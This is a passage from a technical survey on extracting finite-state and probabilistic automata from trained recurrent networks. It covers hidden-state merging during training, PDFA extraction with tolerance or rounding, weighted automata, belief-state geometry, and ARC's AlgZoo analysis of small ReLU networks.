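- s, the average of |pᵢ|² over the continuations, divided by |δ|², which measures how strongly the outputs respond to the difference between the hidden states.

With a little algebra, their equations become

d|δ|²/dt = −½ rₕ w,  ds/dt = −½ (r_y/N) w,

where t is training time, rₕ and r_y are the effective learning rates of the hidden states and the output functions, and w is the average of pᵢ·(pᵢ − qᵢ). If the correct outputs are the same, w is the average of |pᵢ|², which is positive until the predictions agree. Until then, both the distance and the slope fall.

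The number N appears in only one equation because each hidden state affects the outputs after all N continuations, while each slope Dᵢ affects the output after only one. With more continuations, each slope therefore changes more slowly relative to the hidden states.

### The merger condition

Since w appears in both equations, the quantity

A = |δ|² − cs,  with c = N rₕ/r_y,

stays constant throughout training. It determines how training ends for two hidden states that agree on every continuation. Their predictions must become equal, so either the distance or the slope must reach zero. If A is positive, |δ|² can never fall below A, so the slope reaches zero and the hidden states stay apart. If A is negative, the slope cannot reach zero, so the hidden states merge.

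For example, suppose the learning rates are equal and that |δ|² = 1 and s = 0.5 at the start. With four continuations, A = 1 − 2 = −1 and the states merge. With one continuation, A = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the squared distance falls only to 0.5.

If the correct outputs differ after some continuation, training must keep the hidden states apart. Let Q be the average of |qᵢ|². The final squared distance is then

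A/2 + √(A²/4 + cQ),

which is zero only if Q = 0 and A is zero or negative.

The starting values depend on the initial weights. Suppose that reading a symbol initially multiplies squared distances by a factor of about G, which is less than 1. Then |δ|² starts roughly in proportion to Gᵐ, where m is the length of the shorter of the two strings, and s starts roughly in proportion to Gⁿ, where n is the length of the shortest continuation. The condition for two agreeing hidden states to merge becomes

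N·Gⁿ⁻ᵐ > C,

where C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. In the parity data n = 0, because the network also has to give the correct output when nothing follows.

The condition favours merging when there are more data, the initial weights are smaller, and both strings are longer. Length also has an opposing effect, because each extra symbol roughly halves the number of continuations that fit within the limit of 10. But in the parity experiment, the initial weights shrink a typical distance to about a tenth or less at every step, which easily outweighs the halving.

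### Which states merged

All 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged agreed on every possible future output. This gives the model only limited support, because a network that classifies every training string correctly cannot merge an odd string with an even one. The merged state would have to give two different outputs. In parity, two strings with the same current output also agree on all future outputs.

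Agreeing pairs merged only if the shorter string had at least a certain length, as the condition predicts, but many pairs above that length did not merge. The training strings form about a million pairs with equal parity, so if the count of merged pairs comes from a single network, about nine in ten agreeing pairs never merged. Van Rossem and Saxe suggest that some hidden states never came close enough for the local attraction to act on them.

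The final automaton therefore had many redundant states. Hopcroft's algorithm, a fast form of partition refinement, reduced it to the two-state parity automaton.

Van Rossem and Saxe also varied the amount of training data and the initial weight scale. Every network fitted its training data, but accuracy on 30 strings of length 100 jumped from chance to 100% once there were enough data and the initial weights were small enough. The number of states fell sharply at the same boundary. Networks with too little data or too large initial weights kept a tree of memorised strings, while the rest had a finite automaton.

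Networks trained on random automata with up to seven states behaved similarly, as did a parity network with tanh units. The random automata are the more useful check, because several of their states can share an output. But both replications started from smaller weights than the original experiment, so they do not show that one weight scale works for every task or architecture.

### Why the tree comes first

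The model described so far does not explain why the network builds a tree first, because it predicts that agreeing hidden states only move closer together. Van Rossem and Saxe therefore analysed a second version, which keeps the point of linear approximation fixed and lets the two hidden states move at different speeds. Agreeing states can then move apart before they merge, because one moves ahead of the other.

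The hidden states of longer strings should move faster because the network applies the same recurrent weights more times to produce them. The experiment supports this explanation, since pairs that eventually merged were more likely to separate first if the strings differed more in length.

Both versions simplify training considerably by treating the hidden states and output functions as independently adjustable, although all of them depend on the same weights. They also consider only two hidden states at a time and omit noise, regularisation and the details of the architecture. The linear approximation worked well. For pairs that merged, the next term in the expansion was on average at most a tenth as large as the linear one. But because C is unknown, the theory can predict which changes favour merging but not the exact string length or amount of data at which merging begins.

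### Noise and saturation

The stable clusters in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* came from noise during training. Each of 20 tanh units received its own previous value multiplied by a random number as an extra input. This noise changes a tanh unit's output much less when the output is near 1 or −1 than when it is near zero, so training pushed the active units towards 1 or −1. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights pushed unnecessary units towards zero, where the noise vanishes because it is proportional to the unit's previous value.

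In a network trained on Tomita's third language, only four units remained active, and the hidden states formed eight compact clusters. Minimisation reduced these to the five states of the correct automaton. A network that added numbers in base 4 had 14 clusters, although a Moore machine needs only eight states, one for each combination of carry and output digit. Only one unit in this network fed back into the recurrent layer, presumably to store the carry. Clusters with the same value of this unit therefore had the same successors, even when their other units differed.

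The noisy networks, trained on strings of at most 100 symbols, stayed 100% accurate on strings of a million. An ordinary LSTM began to fail at around 300,000 symbols on Tomita's third language and much earlier on a task that required remembering the first symbol. The noisy networks also had a different architecture, so this comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the noise.

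Training for longer may also bring hidden states together. Merrill and Tsilivis's networks reached 100% accuracy on the development strings within one or two passes through the data, but the researchers trained them for about 20 more. During the extra training, the automata extracted for the first six Tomita languages tended to shrink, even before minimisation, despite occasional sharp increases in size. For the sixth language, the extraction method also needed fewer sample strings to find the correct automaton after 20 passes than after two.

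Merrill and Tsilivis speculate that growing weights saturate the tanh units and so bring hidden states together. Anselmi's loss discourages this growth. Merrill and Tsilivis's method merges vectors that point in nearly the same direction, so a smaller state count does not mean the hidden states have become identical.

### Networks with linear updates

Saturation can remove small errors because tanh is nonlinear. A network whose updates are linear apart from a constant cannot remove them in every direction. For parity, the string 11 returns the automaton to whichever state it started in, and reading such a string applies some update h → Vh + u. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) points out that if the network has several hidden states for "even" and reading 11 only permutes them, their average stays fixed.

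The same holds for "odd". If the two averages are m₀ and m₁, subtracting their updates gives

V(m₁ − m₀) = m₁ − m₀.

If the averages differ, errors in the direction between them are exactly as large after the network reads 11 as before. Having several hidden states per automaton state does not help such a network correct these errors.

Some extra information in a hidden state is harmful. *The Automaton Underneath* (2026) studies linear recurrent networks that multiply the hidden state by a matrix for each symbol and, in some versions, also add a vector that depends on the symbol. Networks without the added vector learned exact automata and stayed correct on strings of up to 512 symbols. Networks with the added vector fitted strings of 32 symbols but failed on longer ones.

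Even when training started from an exact solution with the added vectors set to zero, these vectors grew and the network lost its accuracy on long strings. The tasks were parity and three that track permutations. In the smallest networks able to solve them, removing the added vectors after training restored exact behaviour in 18 of 20 runs. The correct automaton was still present, but the added vectors had disturbed it. The resulting differences between hidden states changed the outputs on long strings, so they were not redundant.

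### Quantised hidden states

A recurrent network has finitely many states if each of its units can take only a few values. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, imposed this limit on networks that were already trained. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a vector and then reconstructs it, on the recurrent network's hidden states. Each unit in the autoencoder's compressed layer could only be −1, 0 or 1. They then inserted the autoencoder into the recurrent loop and, where performance had dropped, trained the combined network to match the original's outputs.

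The table shows how many distinct patterns of these values occurred on Tomita's languages, and how many states remained after minimisation.

| Language | Patterns, 8 units | After minimisation | Patterns, 16 units | After minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 2 | 28 | 2 |
| 2 | 13 | 3 | 14 | 3 |
| 3 | 34 | 5 | 39 | 5 |
| 4 | 17 | 4 | 18 | 4 |
| 5 | 192 | 115 | 316 | 4 |
| 6 | 100 | 12 | 518 | 11 |
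| 7 | 25 | 5 | 107 | 5 |

Making the hidden states discrete did not reduce them to the minimum number. Networks with 16 units always produced more patterns than networks with eight, even when both led to the same minimal automaton. The method found the correct automaton for every language except the sixth, but it needed 16 units for the fifth, where its accuracy with eight was 96%.

Koul and colleagues also applied the method to networks that play Atari games. For Pong, minimisation reduced about 380 states to three or four. Part of this reduction may come from missing transitions, as in the experiment of Jacobsson and colleagues. The transition table is built from observed play, and where it has a gap, minimisation can fill in whichever successor state allows more states to be merged.

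### Learned centroids

Other networks include a limited set of states from the start of training. In *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022) add k trainable vectors, called centroids, to a recurrent network. After the usual update produces a vector u, the network computes a weight for each centroid sᵢ,

αᵢ = exp(u·sᵢ/T) / (exp(u·s₁/T) + … + exp(u·sₖ/T)),

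and its new hidden state is α₁s₁ + … + αₖsₖ. This is a softmax over the centroids with temperature T. As T approaches zero, the network moves to the single centroid with the largest u·sᵢ. If the network carries nothing else from step to step, it then becomes a finite automaton with at most k states.

The vectors u that lead to a given centroid form a convex region, like the decision region of an argmax readout. But these regions are part of the update itself, and there can be many more of them than output classes.

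In the main experiment, each network had 100 units, 50 centroids and T = 1. On each of the five Tomita languages tested, the network used only as many centroids as the minimal automaton has states, although the loss did not penalise using more. The fifth and sixth of Tomita's seven languages were left out because an ordinary network had not reached full training accuracy on them within an hour. At T = 1 the hidden states are still mixtures of centroids, so they match the automaton's states only approximately, though most of the weight usually fell on one centroid.

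A network with few hidden vectors can still have many states if it has other memory. An LSTM version learned balanced parentheses using mostly two centroids, one for accepting and one for rejecting. It kept the nesting depth in its cell state, which the centroids do not restrict, so its full state could take many more than two values.

### Reducing piecewise-linear networks

A similar problem arises when recurrent networks learn to reproduce a physical system's movement. In *From Redundancy to Minimality*, Tamura and Tanaka (2026) study networks in which only P units use ReLU and the rest are linear. The state space therefore divides into at most 2ᴾ regions, and within each the update is linear plus a constant. Adding ReLU units makes training more reliable but usually increases the number of regions the network visits.

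A fixed point is a state where the system stays if nothing disturbs it. Under mild conditions, the linear update in each region has at most one fixed point in that region, so a network that reproduces Q separate fixed points needs at least Q regions. Since the network has at most 2ᴾ regions, P must be at least log₂ Q. These limits may be too low, because the network may also need regions without fixed points to connect the others.

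Tamura and Tanaka train a network with ten ReLU units and then look for units they can make linear. Making a unit linear removes a boundary and merges the regions on either side. They reject any change that would merge two regions with different fixed points. They then retrain the smaller network while gradually replacing the selected ReLU functions with linear ones, using the original network's behaviour as a guide.

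The table compares this method with training a small network directly, using 30 random starts for each task. Success means the network met the task's criteria with a minimal representation. The Chua and Dadras systems are chaotic. A flip-flop task requires the network to store bits until an input pulse changes them.

| Task | Direct training | Reduction and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Chua system, 3 scrolls | 23% | 82% |
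| Chua system, 4 scrolls | 3% | 49% |
| Chua system, 5 scrolls | 3% | 8% |
| Dadras system | 0% | 15% |
| Flip-flop, 2 bits | 48% | 92% |
| Flip-flop, 3 bits | 29% | 78% |

For most of these tasks, a small network can represent the solution, but training rarely finds it. Extra regions make the solution easier to find, and many of them can be removed after training. The method still often fails on the harder systems, and the reduced networks for the Dadras system placed only 22% of the fixed points correctly.

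"Minimal" here refers to the number of linear regions, not the number of future-equivalence groups. An automaton needs four states to remember two bits, one for each combination of values. The reference solution for the 2-bit flip-flop has nine fixed points: four stable ones for the stored values and five others between them. A piecewise-linear network needs at least nine regions to reproduce all nine points, more than twice the number of states in the automaton.

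## Networks that output probabilities or read real numbers

Many recurrent networks use a softmax readout to predict the next symbol or the end of the string. The corresponding automaton is a probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA), a Moore machine whose outputs are probability distributions. It moves between states by fixed rules, as a DFA does, but each state has a distribution over the next symbol instead of an "accept" or "reject" label.

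Future-equivalence is defined as before, but distributions vary continuously, so we have to decide which of them count as the same output.

### Equal predictions are too coarse

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a source that repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a fresh random bit each time. A predictor starts at an unknown point in the pattern. After 01 the random bit must come next, so the predictor gives 0 and 1 a probability of ½ each. After 10 it also gives ½ to each, but here because either the 0 was the random bit and 0 comes next, or the 1 was the random bit and 1 comes next. Another 0 before or after 10 separates the two cases. After 010 the next symbol must be 0, and after 100 it must be 1.

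Perfect prediction of this source takes seven states, named here by the shortest string that leads to each:

| State | Probability that 0 comes next | After reading 0 | After reading 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 00 | 01 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 10 | 11 |
| 00 | 0 | never happens | 01 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 00 | 01 |
| 11 | 1 | 00 | never happens |

Three of the states predict ½. Grouping states by equal softmax outputs (logits that differ only by a shared constant) would merge these three, and one round of partition refinement separates them again.

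The two "never happens" entries are a complication that accept-or-reject tasks don't have. A softmax network gives every symbol some positive probability, and it reaches some hidden state even after a string that the source cannot produce. The training data don't constrain its predictions from there. *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) defines a version of future-equivalence that allows for symbols of probability zero, and applies it to text generation with GPT-2.

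### Why a tolerance defines no states

Requiring output probabilities to be exactly equal is too strict for a trained network. Where the source gives a symbol probability ½, the network may predict 0.4998 after one string and 0.5003 after another. If these count as different outputs, the number of states can grow without limit.

An obvious remedy is to ignore small differences. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, treat two distributions as equal if no symbol's probability differs by more than a tolerance t. But this relation is not transitive. Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024), in *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, show the problem with t = 0.15 and three distributions over two symbols:

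(0.4, 0.6),  (0.5, 0.5),  (0.6, 0.4).

The first and second distributions are within the tolerance of each other, as are the second and third, but the first and third differ by 0.2. The second could be grouped with either of the others, and the tolerance doesn't determine which.

How we group the distributions can change the size of the automaton. Suppose each of three distributions belongs to one state, and reading the symbol a leads from the first state to the second, from the second to the third, and from the third to itself. If we group the second distribution with the third, both of their states lead back to that group, so two states are enough. If we group the second with the first, reading a keeps the first state in the group but takes the second state out of it, so refinement separates them and all three states remain.

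Sometimes no finite grouping exists, even though a very small automaton would be accurate enough. Carrasco and colleagues prove this with a source that has one letter, a, and an end symbol. The probability of another a is 0.4 if the string so far has length 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and so on, with gaps that keep growing, and 0.6 otherwise. A one-state automaton that always predicts 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.1. But strings of length 3 and 10 cannot share a group, because three more letters give lengths 6 and 13, where the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, and that difference is outside the tolerance. Because the gaps grow, the same is true of any two of the special lengths, so each of them needs its own group.

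A tolerance is therefore a reasonable standard for judging a finished automaton, but it cannot define the automaton's states.

### Rounding and ranking

We can sort distributions into classes by giving each one a label and grouping those with the same label, since "has the same label as" is always transitive. In *Towards Efficient Active Learning of PDFA*, Mayr, Yovine and colleagues (2022) assign labels by rounding. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into κ equal intervals and label each distribution with the list of intervals that contain its probabilities. The three distributions above have the same label when κ = 3 and three different labels when κ = 10.

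Other labels keep only the ranking of the symbols by likelihood, or only the most likely symbol (the argmax readout). Carrasco and colleagues prove that every such labelling has its own version of the Myhill–Nerode theorem. If the number of classes is finite, the smallest automaton is unique except for the distribution each state outputs, which can be any distribution with the right label.

Ranking, like argmax, divides the hidden-state space into convex polyhedra. The boundaries from rounding are usually curved when there are three or more outputs.

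Rounding also requires an arbitrary choice of where to put the interval boundaries. With κ = 10, the predictions 0.4998 and 0.5003 fall into different intervals, while 0.41 and 0.49 fall into the same one. Weiss and colleagues considered rounding but preferred a tolerance for this reason. If a true probability lies on a boundary, tiny errors in the trained network can split one intended state into several.

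Using fewer labels doesn't always give a smaller automaton. Mayr, Yovine and colleagues (2023) give a five-state PDFA as an example in *A Congruence-based Approach to Active Automata Learning from Neural Language Models*. Rounding with κ = 2 gives its five distributions only two labels, but all five states remain, because any two states with the same label lead to different labels after some further symbols. Labelling each distribution by its most likely symbol gives three labels, and the automaton shrinks to three states. One labelling is sure to need no more states than another only if it merges all the distributions that the other merges. Labelling by the most likely symbol meets this condition relative to labelling by the full ranking of symbols, which leaves four states in the example.

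### Probabilistic automata from trained networks

The learning algorithm of Mayr and colleagues resembles L* but stores its tests in a tree instead of a table. Each leaf is a state, and each inner node holds a continuation. To place a string, the algorithm appends the top node's continuation to it, runs the network on the result, labels the predicted distribution and follows the branch with that label. It repeats this at each node until it reaches a leaf, and adds a new leaf if no branch has the right label. When the resulting automaton disagrees with the network on a sampled string, the algorithm replaces a leaf with a new inner node that has two leaves.

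They applied it to an LSTM trained on 1,400 TATA boxes, short stretches of DNA that help control genes and contain mostly the letters A and T. The number of states depended heavily on what counted as the same prediction:

| Label | States |
|---|---|
| Every probability, rounded to an interval of width 0.1 | 811 |
| Order of the symbols | 299 |
| Most likely symbol | 79 |
| Whether A and T together are at least as likely as C and G | 54 |

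All four automata passed a final comparison with the network on strings sampled from the training data. Those strings have six letters, so the comparison does not cover longer ones. There are only 5,461 strings of at most six letters over a four-letter alphabet, so an automaton with 811 states is a modest compression.

A second LSTM, trained on log files with 30 different symbols, was much harder. Every run reached its time limit of 10,000 seconds. Rounding with κ = 3 produced 660 states and an error of 3% on test logs, while κ = 10 produced 7,289 states and an error of 62%. The two errors are not directly comparable, because each run counts a prediction as correct if it has the right label, and the labels depend on κ. With κ = 3 the label is very coarse. Apart from exact ties, at most two symbols can have a probability of ⅓ or more, so the label records little beyond which symbols are likely.

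Weiss and colleagues group similar rows of their table, split any group whose members are not all within a tolerance t of each other, and then split further until every transition is well defined. With t = 0.1, they recovered the exact structure of automata with 9, 5 and 4 states from LSTMs trained on them. On ten networks trained on languages from a prediction contest, the search usually stopped at its limit of about 5,000 states. In one case it stopped far too early, at a one-state automaton that differed from the network in its most likely symbol 38% of the time. When they halved the tolerance and stopped skipping rare strings, they got a 152-state automaton that differed 9% of the time.

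### Networks with step activations

In *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata*, Svete and Cotterell (2023) study Elman networks whose units output 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise, so each network has a finite number of possible hidden states. They prove that these networks and probabilistic deterministic finite automata (PDFAs) can define the same set of probability distributions over strings.

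A network with D units that are each either 0 or 1 has at most 2ᴰ hidden states. To convert it into an automaton, we make each hidden vector a state, take the transitions from the network's update, and use the softmax output as each state's distribution. This requires no rounding or clustering. The construction works for any readout, because the activation alone makes the set of hidden states finite.

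For the other direction, Svete and Cotterell build a network from a given PDFA, with one unit for each pair of a state and a symbol. Exactly one unit is on at any time, and it stands for the current state and the symbol that led there. When the network reads a symbol y,

- the recurrent weights send a signal of 1 to every pair (q', y') for which the current state moves to q' on y',
- the input weights send a signal of 1 to every pair that contains y, and
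- a bias of −1 keeps a unit off unless it receives both signals.

The PDFA is deterministic, so only one pair receives both. Each column of the readout matrix holds the logarithms of one state's probabilities, and softmax turns them back into probabilities. Softmax cannot produce an exact zero unless a logit is −∞, so Svete and Cotterell use sparsemax, a related function that can produce zeros from finite logits.

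This network usually has redundant hidden states. If the automaton can enter a state q on either 0 or 1, the network has a separate hidden vector for each case, and the two vectors are future-equivalent.

The network is also large. Svete and Cotterell show that, in general, the number of units needed for a PDFA with N states must grow in proportion to N, because the states' N distributions can be unrelated and the readout matrix has to store all of them. A network for an ordinary DFA with N states may need only about √N units for a fixed alphabet.

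The theorem does not apply to most trained networks. A step function has no useful slope for gradient descent, so practical networks use smooth or piecewise-linear units, which can reach infinitely many hidden states in exact arithmetic. Step networks also cannot represent some probabilistic automata with random transitions, because these automata have no deterministic equivalent.

### Weighted automata

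A weighted automaton of dimension n consists of a row vector α, a matrix A for each symbol, and a column vector β. It assigns to the string w = w₁…wₘ the number

f(w) = α A_w₁ A_w₂ … A_wₘ β.

The vector α A_w₁ … A_wₘ serves as a hidden state, and each symbol updates it linearly. *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (2018) proves that, on strings of symbols, weighted automata compute exactly the same functions as second-order recurrent networks with linear activations. In a second-order network, the input determines which matrix multiplies the hidden state.

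A weighted automaton of dimension 2 can count the 1s in a binary string. Its vector starts at (1, 0), a 1 changes (1, n) to (1, n + 1), a 0 changes nothing, and the output is the second entry. No finite automaton can match it, because the vector takes infinitely many values and each gives a different output.

The two kinds of machine can be compared using the Hankel matrix of f, an infinite table with a row for every string u, a column for every continuation v, and the entry f(uv). The number of different rows is the number of Myhill–Nerode classes. *Singular value automata and approximate minimization* (2017) restates a theorem that the rank, or number of linearly independent rows, is the dimension of the smallest weighted automaton for f. In the counting example, each entry is the number of 1s in u plus the number of 1s in v. There are infinitely many different rows, but each is a linear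 combination of a row of 1s and the row that counts the 1s in v.

Minimising such a network therefore means removing the dimensions of its unobservable subspace, which leaves a smaller vector space. Papers on weighted automata often call n the "number of states", which can mislead because the machine may reach infinitely many vectors.

Experiments have to determine which kind of automaton better describes a given trained network. Weiss and colleagues compared their PDFAs with weighted automata extracted from the same ten contest networks. The PDFA had the lower error on eight of the ten, but on one language the most likely symbol under a weighted automaton of dimension 150 differed from the LSTM's 5.3% of the time, against 8.4% for a PDFA with 4,988 states. On six of the ten, a table of which symbol tends to follow the last few symbols beat both kinds of automaton.

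### Beliefs about a hidden source

A hidden Markov model is a source with finitely many hidden states. At each step it emits a symbol and moves to another hidden state at random. An observer sees only the symbols, so at best it can keep a belief, which assigns a probability to each hidden state.

Let η be the belief, written as a row vector, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j. After seeing x, the new belief is

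η' = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. The numerator gives the joint probability of seeing x and ending in each state, and the denominator rescales these numbers so that they add up to 1. Apart from the rescaling, this is the update of a weighted automaton.

The belief also determines the probability of every possible future, which is η times the matrices of the future symbols times **1**. Two histories with equal beliefs are therefore future-equivalent. Future-equivalent histories can still have different beliefs if the source has redundant hidden states. The distance between beliefs is also meaningful, unlike the distance between states of a finite automaton. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) notes that histories with nearby belief vectors must lead to similar predictions.

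The source that repeats 0, 1, R has three hidden states, one for each place in the pattern. The seven states in the table are the seven beliefs an observer can have about the source's current place. After 10, the observer gives probability ½ each to the places before 0 and before 1. Shai and colleagues describe a source called Mess3 that also has three hidden states, and three symbols, but the observer's possible beliefs form an infinite fractal inside a triangle. A finite automaton can therefore predict Mess3 only approximately.

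Trained networks seem to represent beliefs. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a source that emits two random bits followed by their exclusive-or. This source has 36 beliefs, many of which lead to the same next-symbol prediction. The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's activations to the beliefs. Distances between mapped activations matched distances between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95) but matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31), so the network kept distinctions it did not need for predicting the next symbol.

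Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, also found belief geometry in recurrent networks, including LSTMs. A linear map plus a constant recovered the beliefs from the trained networks' activations, with far larger errors for networks with random weights. Two of their sources have no hidden Markov model with finitely many states, but do have a linear description in a few dimensions. One of these descriptions is that of a single qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory. The networks matched these low-dimensional descriptions even though they were ordinary, non-quantum networks.

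This kind of map is a probe with real-valued targets, and it needs the same controls as other probes. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on sources with four hidden states and found that a probe recovered beliefs from untrained copies about as well as from the trained networks. A probe given only the last four symbols did as well or better. For these sources, a good fit is therefore little evidence of what training contributed. Results like those of Riechers and colleagues are stronger because random networks failed the same test.

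X also tested when a discrete description works, by sorting the activations into four clusters and estimating the transitions between them. When the symbols almost revealed the source's hidden state, the estimated transition probabilities were fairly close to the true ones, though again hardly better than those from an untrained network. When the symbols carried little information, the estimates were no better than chance. This is expected if the underlying quantity is a belief, because a belief is near a corner of its range only when the observer is almost certain.

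### Networks that generate a hidden Markov process

A network can also imitate a hidden Markov source instead of predicting it. Torre, Viscione and colleagues trained ReLU networks to turn random noise into sequences with the same statistics as a given source (*Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, October 2025). These networks read no symbols, so they have no observations from which to form a belief about the source's hidden state. They could in principle track the state directly, with one stable region for each hidden state.

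Without noise, the network's hidden state always settled at a single fixed point, whatever the source. With noise, it moved around a closed orbit, slowly in some regions and quickly between them. Each slow region corresponded to an output class. A small group of units, which Torre and colleagues call "kick neurons", started the fast transitions after enough noise had built up.

Some sources were chains of two to five hidden states whose output probabilities change gradually from one end of the chain to the other. Adding hidden states to the chain did not add slow regions to the orbit. Instead, the networks produced the intermediate probabilities through the angle between the readout vectors and the plane of the orbit. For sources with more complex transitions, the networks developed several connected orbits.

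Counting slow regions would therefore underestimate the number of hidden states in the longer chains. The networks may not have needed all those states, however. Three of the four measures of success concern single outputs or pairs of successive outputs, and a process with fewer hidden states might score well on these.

### AlgZoo: networks that read real numbers

Real-valued inputs also remove the finite alphabet. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released AlgZoo, a set of small networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks. In the task ARC has studied most, the network reads a fixed number of real values and must output the position of the second largest. The networks have ReLU units, no biases and one logit for each position.

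The smallest network has two hidden units and 10 parameters. It reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second largest is the smaller one. Even this task has infinitely many states. For any two different values of x₀, some x₁ lies between them and requires a different answer for each, so every real number is its own future-equivalence class.

ARC gives exact weights for the task. After the first number, the two hidden units are ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀), which together record x₀. The second update turns them into

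ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁),

and the readout subtracts one from the other. The logits are then x₁ − x₀ for the first position and x₀ − x₁ for the second, so the larger logit always marks the smaller number.

The trained network comes close to this. The difference between its logits (second minus first) is a piecewise-linear function of the inputs, with six pieces separated by rays from the origin. On each piece, the difference equals a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with both coefficients positive. On four of the pieces, the relative size of the coefficients guarantees the right sign. On the other two, a₀ and a₁ agree to within about one part in 2¹¹ (2,048), so the network's decision boundary, a₀x₀ = a₁x₁, almost coincides with the correct one, x₀ = x₁.

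The error rate follows from the angle between these two lines, which is about 1/4,096 of a radian. The network is wrong in two thin wedges between them, one on each side of the origin. ARC tests it on independent Gaussian inputs, which favour no direction, so the chance of an error is the wedges' share of the full circle:

(1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000.

This is very close to the error rate ARC measured. ARC considers the network fully understood because the calculation predicts its accuracy from the weights alone and relies on no more coincidences than training plausibly had to produce.

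The same approach becomes harder as networks grow, because the number of linear pieces can rise exponentially with the length of the input. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases for a 32-parameter network that reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. It considers this network more or less understood.

The next network ARC studied closely has 16 hidden units and 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. A perfect solution has to remember the two largest values so far and their positions, which is a mixture of continuous and discrete memory. ARC found part of such a mechanism. Two units, u and v, follow approximately

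u' = ReLU(u + v),  v' = ReLU(x − u − v),

where x is the new number. If u + v is the largest value so far (or 0, if all were negative), then u' is that old maximum and v' is the amount by which x exceeds it, so u' + v' is the new maximum. Three further units compute similar maxima minus the latest number, two of them leaving out one recent input.

ARC extended this idea to every position and built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but it needs 22 hidden units. Most of the trained network's other 11 units have denser connections, and ARC could not match them to units in the hand-built version. The approximations also introduce errors that ARC has not bounded. ARC therefore could not derive the 95.3% from the weights as efficiently as one can estimate it by running the network on random inputs, and it published that problem as an open challenge.
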